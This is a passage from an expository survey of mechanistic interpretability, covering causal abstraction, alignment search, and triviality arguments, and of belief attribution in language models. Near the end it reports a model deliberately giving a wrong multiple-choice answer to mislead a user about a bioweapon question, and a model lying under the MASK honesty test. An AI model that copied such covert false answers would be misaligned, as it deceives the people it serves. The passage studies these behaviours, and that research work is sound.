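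The rival algorithm's comparisons couldn't be elsewhere in the hidden layers either. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both leave every hidden value at 0, although the first and third numbers match only in 0, 0, 0, 0. The hidden layers therefore lack the information that the rival algorithm needs.

The alignment is also limited to certain values of $h_1$ and $h_2$. Suppose we run the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 but force $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to 3. They are equal, so we would read $B_1$ as "same" and the algorithm would answer "yes". But the network's output is 6 − 5.94 = 0.06, which means "no". No input of 0s and 1s sets both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 3. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave the alignment map undefined for intermediate values that no input produces, so such cases don't count against the algorithm. A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore covers only the inputs for which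 someone has defined that claim.

### Why the variables are rarely single neurons

That network's weights were chosen by hand so that each variable would have its own neurons. Nothing in training favors this arrangement, and training tends to spread each variable over many neurons.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. In Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the example network computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

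$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

It answers "yes" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above 0, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

We might guess that $h_1$ carries the first input and $h_2$ the second. To test this, we run the network on the inputs 0, 1 but replace $h_1$ with its value from a run on 1, 1. If the guess is right, the network should behave as if both inputs were 1. The hidden values become 0.60 and 0.94, which give 1.54 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still outputs "no".

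The first input lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which involves both neurons. If we swap only the component along that direction, the hidden values change from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28), the total is 0.08 and the network outputs "yes". In practice, we rotate the hidden values by −20 degrees so that the new axes line up with the two inputs, swap one coordinate and rotate back.

A rotation describes the same activations with different variables, and it loses no information because it can be undone. Geiger, Harding and Icard call any reversible redescription a translation. By their definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. Whether a network meets this definition depends on which translations we allow. Most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*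 (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we allow every translation, any network implements any algorithm under mild assumptions.

### Searching for the right rotation

Nobody can guess the rotation in a layer with thousands of activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, a method that learns the rotation from the effects of swaps.

The researcher first has to write down an algorithm and pick one of its variables, because the algorithm supplies the right answers for the search. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, the researcher runs the algorithm on the base but sets the chosen variable to the value it takes on the source. The network should give the same answer as the algorithm after a successful swap.

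Next, the researcher chooses a place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer at the last token, and how many dimensions $k$ the variable occupies. The original *distributed alignment search* needs a separate search over values of $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns $k$ along with the rotation.

The search then starts from an arbitrary subspace with $k$ dimensions. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations on the base and the source, and let the columns of the matrix $R$ be $k$ perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. The swap replaces $h_b$ with

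$$h = h_b + R(R^{\top} h_s - R^{\top} h_b)$$

This replaces the activations' values inside the subspace with the source's and leaves the rest unchanged. The network then finishes its computation, and if its answer differs from the algorithm's, gradient descent adjusts $R$ to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed, so the search can find structure in the network but cannot train the network to have it.

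Finally, the researcher tests the subspace on pairs that played no part in the search. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps with matching answers}}{\text{number of swaps tested}}$$

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and this is just the ordinary rate of agreement.

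Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on networks trained to do the pair-comparison task, with random lists of numbers as the objects. A search over groups of neurons for the two "same or different" variables reached an accuracy of 0.60 in the first layer, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. With learned rotations, the accuracy was between 0.88 and 1.00, depending on the sizes of the layer and the subspace. These are the best of three attempts, scored on the training data. An alternative algorithm that just stores the first object until the final step also solves the task, but it scored about 0.50. So the networks had learned the algorithm that psychologists had proposed, although the search over groups of neurons did not reveal it.

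The paper also warns that a perfect score can mislead. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car. They found a subspace that seemed to carry the relation between the two words that differed, with an accuracy of 1.00. But within that subspace, they could isolate the identity of a single word with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The subspace held the two words, and swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. In the pair-comparison networks, the same check stayed at chance, which suggests that those networks had computed sameness and discarded the objects.

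### The same method in a language model

More recently, in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used these tools to test which of two algorithms Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, uses to calculate with months. The model can usually say which month comes six months after August. They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The other algorithm was counting round a circle, as on a clock face, which seemed plausible because the model's activations for the months form a circle.

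They first used distributed alignment search. Just before the MLP in layer 18, it let them swap the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95 per cent accuracy. For example, putting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" makes the model output "December". Just after that MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and a variable for the answer appeared.

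These scores show where the model combines its inputs, but not how, because counting round a circle also needs a starting month, a number of months and an answer. To tell the two algorithms apart, the researchers swapped activations between questions about months and ordinary sums, where the algorithms would give different results. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into a sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60 per cent of these swaps into sums gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, and none made the model name a month.

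Totals of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but after a swap they produced different numbers. A model that had counted round the circle of months could not have distinguished them at this point. The swaps also explained some of the model's mistakes. When asked for the month twenty months after October, the model gives the wrong answer, but it has often computed the total of 30 correctly and then failed to convert it into a month.

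### Scores below 100 per cent

Algorithms rarely match large models perfectly, so researchers usually settle for approximate abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define this by three choices: how to measure the difference between the network's result and the algorithm's, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the differences into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy checks only whether the final answers match and takes the average, but one could take the worst case instead. If an algorithm fails on one swap in a hundred, its average score is 99 per cent, but its worst-case score is as bad as possible. The worst-case score may matter more if the failures involve dangerous requests. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, point out that researchers have not agreed on which of the many related definitions suits which situation.

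An average accuracy can also hide a pattern in the failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to work out whether "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$" is true, where each of the three parts is true half the time. At one place in layer 7, they found a subspace that seemed to carry the final answer, with an accuracy of about 0.78. They then sorted the inputs into two groups within which swaps almost always worked. Swaps between the groups often failed. "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true in one group and false in the other, where the final answer was therefore the value of $o_3$.

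An accuracy of 0.78 is about what we would expect if the subspace carried only $o_3$. Two random inputs agree about "$o_1$ and $o_2$" five eighths of the time, and then the swap always gives the predicted answer. When they disagree, it gives that answer half the time, by chance. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.5, or 0.81. So the score of 0.78 did not mean that the subspace was a slightly noisy copy of the answer. When Li and colleagues added a variable for "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the algorithm, they found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the network.

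### When the less accurate algorithm is the better explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a case where it seems wrong to keep revising an algorithm until it fits a network perfectly. Suppose a network does the pair-comparison task with shapes, and its only mistake is to treat a hexagon and an octagon as the same. The simple algorithm, which checks whether the shapes are the same, doesn't quite fit, but one that checks whether they are "the same, or a hexagon and an octagon" fits exactly. By the strict definition, the network implements only the second algorithm.

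But with the second algorithm, we can't say that anything went wrong inside the network. Its variable correctly records that the shapes are "the same, or a hexagon and an octagon", and the wrong answer is what the algorithm should output for that value. With the simple algorithm, we can say that the network misrepresented two shapes as the same and that this caused the wrong answer. Many philosophers think that a state represents something only if it could misrepresent it. If they are right, we sometimes have to prefer the algorithm that fits less well in order to say that a network represents something.

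There is also reason to prefer the simple algorithm if the network is part of a larger system that treats the answer as an error and corrects it, because the algorithm then describes what the network is moving towards. The simple algorithm may also predict more, since it gives predictions for shapes that nobody has tested, or for arrows instead of shapes, while a list of known exceptions doesn't cover new cases.

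Some failures should not be ignored for the sake of a simpler description. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the failures depended on whether "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true, and adding that variable led to a better account of the whole network. Adding an exception for a single confused pair of shapes would bring no such improvement. So it makes sense to look for a pattern in the exceptions before calling them errors.

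The same choice arises with false beliefs. Suppose a model answers every question about Australia as if Sydney were the capital. We could say that some internal variable stands for "the city this model treats as the capital", and then its value would always be right. We can say that the model falsely believes Sydney is the capital only if we describe the variable as standing for Australia's actual capital, so that its value is wrong.

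## Why too many algorithms fit the same network

Every test of implementation depends on an alignment map between a network's states and an algorithm's variables. If researchers can use any map, they can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Philosophers raised the same problem earlier, when they argued that an unrestricted map would let even a rock or a wall count as implementing almost any program.

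### Rocks and walls

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple program with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose an automaton switches between states A and B every minute, so that in seven minutes it goes through ABABABA. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. We can call its states in the first minute $s_1$, those in the second $s_2$, and so on. If we define A as "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B as "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through ABABABA too. As Oron Shagrir recounts, John Searle made a similar claim, that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar.

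Putnam was arguing against the view that to have a mind is to run the right program. If a rock runs every program, that view implies that rocks have minds.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam had matched only a single run. The automaton's rule also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. To implement it, the rock would have to go from A to B even if its surroundings had been slightly different. And if the automaton has a state C that leads to D but wasn't reached in that run, the rock would have to be able to be in C, and would have to go to D if it were. Putnam's mapping doesn't pair C with any physical state.

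But Chalmers showed that this requirement is also easy to meet. Take an object that contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays at its initial setting. We write the object's state as [time, setting]. With the dial at 1, we pair [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on with the states that the automaton goes through from its starting state. If this sequence leaves out some state C, we pair [1, 2] with C, [2, 2] with the state after C, and so on, using new dial settings until we have covered every state. All the transitions are then reliable, including those that never happen. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input, and most objects contain something that can serve as a clock and something that can serve as a dial.

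Chalmers treated the automaton's state as a list of values. He required each value to correspond to its own part of the system, and the parts to affect one another as the automaton's rule specifies. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objected to relying on what the system would have done in other circumstances. That objection has little force for neural networks, because researchers want to know what a network would do with other inputs. Shagrir raised a different problem, that one system might meet Chalmers's conditions for several automata at once, and this problem turned out to be severe for neural networks.

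### A theorem about alignment maps

Sutter and colleagues proved that causal abstraction has the same weakness if alignment maps can take any form, as long as they are reversible. If a network solves a task, then every algorithm for that task that could fit inside the network can get a perfect score on interchange interventions. The proof needs five assumptions:

- It is possible to number the inputs one by one, even if there are infinitely many. This is true of texts, because each is a finite string of tokens.
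- Every layer keeps all inputs apart, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activations would make the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

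These assumptions are plausible for many language models. For example, Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail because some models cannot output certain tokens, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The hand-built network that compares pairs doesn't satisfy the second assumption, so it was possible to rule out the rival algorithm that compares the first input with the third.

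### How the map does the work

Suppose another network solves the same comparison task and has a layer of two neurons, where each of the sixteen inputs produces a different pair of activations. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers, so 1, 1, 0, 1 is number 13 and 1, 0, 0, 0 is number 8. Our alignment map converts the two activations into two new coordinates, both of which equal the input's number on an ordinary run. We can then work out the value of any variable in any algorithm from either coordinate, because each coordinate identifies the input.

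Now we run the network on input 13 but take the first coordinate from a run on input 8. The coordinates become (8, 13). No ordinary run produces this pair, so we can make the map convert it back into any unused activations we like. We choose activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. That answer is "yes" if the swapped variable is "the first two inputs match" and "no" if it is the rival algorithm's variable, "the first and third inputs match". Both algorithms therefore pass, each with its own map.

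The general proof does this for every layer and for infinitely many inputs. There are enough real numbers to give each input its own code in every coordinate, and enough unused activations to handle every swap. But the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only computes the answer from the chosen activations.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so the team tried to learn some.

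### Random networks that pass the test

Their first experiments used the pair-comparison task, with lists of four numbers as the objects and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. They compared three kinds of map. One left the neurons as they were, one was linear, as in distributed alignment search, and one was a small reversible neural network. With linear maps, the accuracy for the "same or different" variables fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where those variables were. With the non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The researchers then tried a network with random weights, which had not learned to compare anything, and the most complex map still reached over 80 per cent accuracy.

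The algorithm that just stores the first object until the final step didn't fit, even with non-linear maps. The network's activations did seem to contain the first object, so the non-linear map was probably not powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but finding it can be very hard.

Sutter and colleagues also tested four open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the two largest models learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted all four perfectly when their weights were still random. It also fitted the two trained models that couldn't do the task, though less well.

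These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task. The maps were powerful enough to supply an ability the models lacked.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they will miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow every map, a perfect score is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. There is no agreed principle for deciding which maps to allow between these extremes.

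### Many explanations without elaborate maps

Even if we banned elaborate maps, more than one explanation would remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the researchers could check possible explanations exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

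They began by looking for circuits that still computed XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They could do this in 535.8 ways for the average circuit, which makes more than 45,000 explanations altogether.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. None of these alignments used a rotation or a non-linear map.

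Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

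The totals somewhat exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Both could be true if the network has a backup, like the spare sets of layers that can retrieve Angela Merkel's mother tongue. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so there are few chances to catch a wrong algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But two different algorithms passed the strictest test in use, and a backup is a less convincing explanation in a network with six hidden neurons.

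### When two networks share an algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition also requires a limit on which maps are allowed. With unrestricted maps, every network covered by the theorem would implement every algorithm for its task that fits, so algorithms that work quite differently would count as equivalent. Their test avoids this by measuring how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into another's.

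To run the test, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task. Let $p_1$ be how often the first network is at least as similar to its own variant as to the second network, and let $p_2$ be the same for the second network. The score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

If the networks use the same algorithm, each should be no closer to its own variants than to the other's. Both numbers should then be about one half, which gives a score of 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

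Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. Each network checked whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two used counting to detect duplicates, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the test also detected partial similarity.

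They then used the task of completing a sentence with the right name, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high. If such results hold up, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the findings to a much larger one. But the test requires knowing which components don't matter, and researchers can't use it to choose between two algorithms that fit the same network.

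### Which maps to allow

The proof of the theorem fails if only linear maps are allowed, because a rotation can't look up a separate answer for every swap. The Pythia results give some support to this restriction. As the largest model learned the task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect even before the model was trained. Geiger, Harding and Icard also point out that nobody has found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

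Smaller networks do store some variables that way. In recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, a vector's direction can indicate the symbol while its size indicates the position in the sequence. Researchers who used only linear maps could miss the algorithm in such a network. Linear maps can also be too permissive, since in the Pythia experiments they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

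Another option is to allow non-linear maps but prefer simple ones. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* argues that the older triviality arguments fail on grounds of computational complexity. A similar reply applies to the theorem, because if the map must work out the algorithm's answer for every swap, the map is doing the computing. In the largest Pythia model, maps of only one or two layers became sufficient as training went on, so the map's complexity seems to reflect something about the model. But nobody knows how much extra accuracy should justify a more complex map, and researchers never settled the same question about probes. A rough check is to look for the algorithm in a network with random weights. If a map can find it there, finding it in the trained network with an equally powerful map is weak evidence that the trained network implements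 it.

One could instead require the algorithm's variables to match natural parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions is not enough to locate a variable in the network. One also has to divide the network's variables into blocks and assign a block to each of the algorithm's variables. But if a map can mix the activations first, the blocks may not correspond to anything that looks like a part of the network.

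Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that compares the first two of its four inputs but does nothing with the result. A separate component computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No component records whether the last two inputs match, but we can work this out from the first comparison and the final answer, because an answer of "yes" means that the two comparisons agree. A reversible map can therefore turn this circuit into the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. But changing the value of the first comparison in the algorithm corresponds to rewiring the component that produces the circuit's answer. It seems wrong to say that the circuit gets its answer by comparing two comparisons, but it is harder to say which rule this description breaks. Chalmers doubted that there was any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that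 could rule out such descriptions.

The most useful restriction so far is requiring a map to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest Pythia model, using one set of names to learn the map and another to test it. Even complex maps failed on the new names when the model's weights were random, but when it was fully trained, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear one was reasonably accurate. So this test separated a model that could do the task from one that couldn't, without banning non-linear maps.

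But the result depends on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs. The original experiment also tested on new sentences, but they contained familiar names, and the maps for the random models passed. Researchers therefore have to work out what a map might have memorised and change that in the test inputs.

### Implementing an algorithm without explaining anything

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but are still inclined to keep a permissive definition of implementation. Someone with a suitable map can control the network in the algorithm's terms, changing one variable and leaving the others alone. They think this is enough for the network to implement the algorithm, however strange the map is.

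But they argue that a claim of this kind can be true without explaining much. Researchers usually want to predict how a network will respond to new inputs, change with further training, and handle a task that nobody has fully defined. A good explanation should help them do this, and an algorithm is unlikely to help if the map used to find it has little to do with how the network works.

This seems to be the right demand to make of an explanation, but "implements" is still a very weak claim. In the theorem's construction, we control the network by choosing activations that already lead to the answer we want. If that is enough, a network that correctly answers questions about Paris implements every algorithm for answering them that fits inside it, whether or not the algorithm contains anything like a belief. So the evidence that a network has a belief-like state must come mainly from successful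 predictions.

### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables found on familiar prompts help predict when a model will answer unfamiliar ones correctly. In one of their five tasks, the model says whether an item's price is between two amounts. The algorithm for this task checks whether the price is above the lower amount and below the upper one, then combines the results. The researchers located the algorithm's variables with linear maps, then changed a detail of the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The model made more mistakes, and they tried to predict which answers were wrong.

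In their best method, they take the value of a variable from the run on the new prompt and insert it into runs on many familiar prompts. They then check how strongly those runs favour the answer that the model gave to the new prompt. If $V$ is the variable's value, $B$ is everything else in the activations and $y$ is the answer, they estimate

$$P(y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(y \mid V, B)\big]$$

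which is the average probability of the answer across the familiar prompts. If this is high, the variable is enough to produce the answer, so the model probably used its usual algorithm and is probably right. If it is low, the answer depended on something else about the new prompt. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to do this.

The method predicted correctness about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better, on familiar kinds of prompt. On unfamiliar ones, it was clearly better than both confidence scores and probes trained without regard to what the network uses. On average across the experiments, it improved on earlier methods by 13.84 per cent on a standard measure, the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

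This is good evidence that the located variables matter beyond the prompts Huang and colleagues used to find them. It doesn't show that only one algorithm fits, because another algorithm with the same variable could make the same predictions. The method also requires someone to have already worked out at least part of the algorithm. For a belief that Paris is in France, a comparable test would use geography questions to find the part of the network that carries it, then check whether that part predicts when the model will name the wrong currency for a weekend in Paris.

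## Describing a language model by its beliefs, goals and character

People usually attribute beliefs to a language model based on its answers, without looking for the part of the network that implements those beliefs. Some philosophers think that attributing a belief to the model is correct as long as doing so keeps predicting what the model does, whatever happens inside the network.

### The intentional stance

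Dennett's intentional stance is one of several ways to predict what a system will do. We can predict its behavior from its physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. To take the intentional stance, we work out which beliefs and desires a rational agent should have in the system's situation, then predict that the system will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

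Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that if we know two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. If a dog goes to the table and we know it wants food, we can infer that it believes there is food on the table. An animal's desires are fairly easy to guess, because most of its behaviour is for feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. A language model's desires, if it has any, are much less clear, so we often have to guess its beliefs and desires at the same time.

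In one test, a user gave the model Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help make a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter, but often went on to explain that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it probably wanted both to refuse and to obey the instruction to answer with a single letter, although the wrong letter by itself looks like an attempt to deceive the user.

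Interpretationism is the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes this definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. Representationalists, such as Fodor, also require a structure inside the system that stands for what it believes. Smith and colleagues think that such a structure might be enough for belief, but that a system could have beliefs without one.

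The definition leaves open how good the predictions have to be and what we should compare them with. The rule "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behaviour as well as saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. The rule is also simpler, so attributing beliefs to the thermostat doesn't help us predict it. With a language model, the only other way to predict as much of its behaviour may be to run the whole network.

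### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply. We could predict its answers about Paris very well by attributing beliefs to it, even though it only looks up replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself.

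Nobody could build a machine that stores a separate answer for every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of only 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A real system that handles such a wide range of prompts must use the same internal machinery for many of them. Good behaviour is therefore evidence of internal structure, even if we don't make that structure part of the definition of belief. But the evidence is weak if the test is small, because a model can memorise the answers to a hundred questions.

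The network may also contain nothing that corresponds to the belief. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could learn to expect this, but the program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because it finds each one separately by searching through possible moves. If a model's beliefs were like this, a researcher would not find a part of the network that implements them.

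### Belief or role-play

Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt from MASK, a test of honesty in language models. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured him that they were, which counts as a lie under MASK. But Gemini also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, Gemini often guessed AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users.

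They also told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then kept identifying itself as Qwen, and it was very difficult to change its answer without convincing evidence or something close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's training). By contrast, after a MASK prompt, telling a model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

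Smith and colleagues think the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, though Gemini may just have been obeying its instructions. Two results make a change of belief more likely. The prompt "pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, and Gemini responded to evidence, as we would expect if it held a belief. However, Gemini could have treated "you are Qwen" as the stricter instruction.

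A language model's beliefs seem to depend much more on context than those of a person, who rarely changes their mind because someone hands them a script. A researcher who establishes what a model believes in one conversation therefore can't assume that it believes the same thing in another. Conversation also provides little independent evidence of what a model believes, because a chatbot's only actions may be further statements, whereas we can catch a person acting against what they say.

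### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict what it will say next. They gave nine models three kinds of cases, 500 of each, in which something was unknown: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

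If the model has a degree of belief that the patient is ill, a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 answers. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The values of $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine how strong the belief must be before the model tends to say yes, and how sharply its answers change around that point. They are the same for every patient, and only $z$ differs. The formula has to be simple for the same reason that researchers restrict alignment maps. One real number can encode any set of answers if we may decode it however we like.

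The researchers fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on new ones. They estimated $z$ from the model's statements about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then estimated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the statements. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

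Some prompts described the same decision in different ways. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking if the probability of illness is above one third. The same threshold applies to testing a patient if missing a sick one is twice as bad as testing a healthy one. Weaker models applied different thresholds to such prompts, often a higher one for bets. These differences almost disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder plotted the thresholds. For the best models, predictions also remained accurate on kinds of prompt and subject not used to fit the formula. Asking only for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

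The researchers also tested how much these beliefs depend on the model and how much on the particular run. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so the same model can come to believe different things about the same facts in different runs.

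This is good evidence that strong models use information consistently across quite different questions, but it shows belief only in a thin sense. A medical risk calculator connected to the 16 questions would also pass the test, and so would Block's machine. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. A belief, such as the belief that Paris is in France, should also combine with other beliefs to guide actions over time, but their test covers only single decisions about one unknown.

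### Choices and stated reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models can name what drives their choices. They asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each drug was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to the treatment. Neither option was ever better on every attribute. Similar problems covered public policies and software. They tested four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning.

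For each model and subject, the researchers used choices on 400 problems to estimate a weight $\beta_f$ for each attribute $f$. If $d_f$ is the number of levels by which option A is better than B on that attribute, then

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{choose A}) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Freedman and Toni call the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice its driver. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety, and that A is two levels safer but one level less effective. Safety contributes 1.6 in favour of A and efficacy 1.2 against it. The total is 0.4, so if $\beta_0$ is 0 and the other attributes are equal, the model chooses A about 60 per cent of the time, and safety is the driver.

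On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices. The attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. Models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on the drug's label, so they were not naming attributes at random. Many of the mismatches occurred when the driver was only slightly ahead of the next attribute, and the disagreement fell to 11 per cent when the driver was well ahead.

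The wording of the question might also cause some of the disagreement. In the example, a model could reasonably call efficacy the most important attribute because it has the larger weight, even though safety decided this case. But the driver identified by the formula usually mattered more to the choice than the attribute the model named. In 314 problems where the two differed, removing the driver changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36 per cent.

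Freedman and Toni call this a weak kind of "superficial belief". They base the term on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on stable patterns of behaviour. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that asking a strong model how likely something is works better than asking a model why it made a choice.

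### The model as a character

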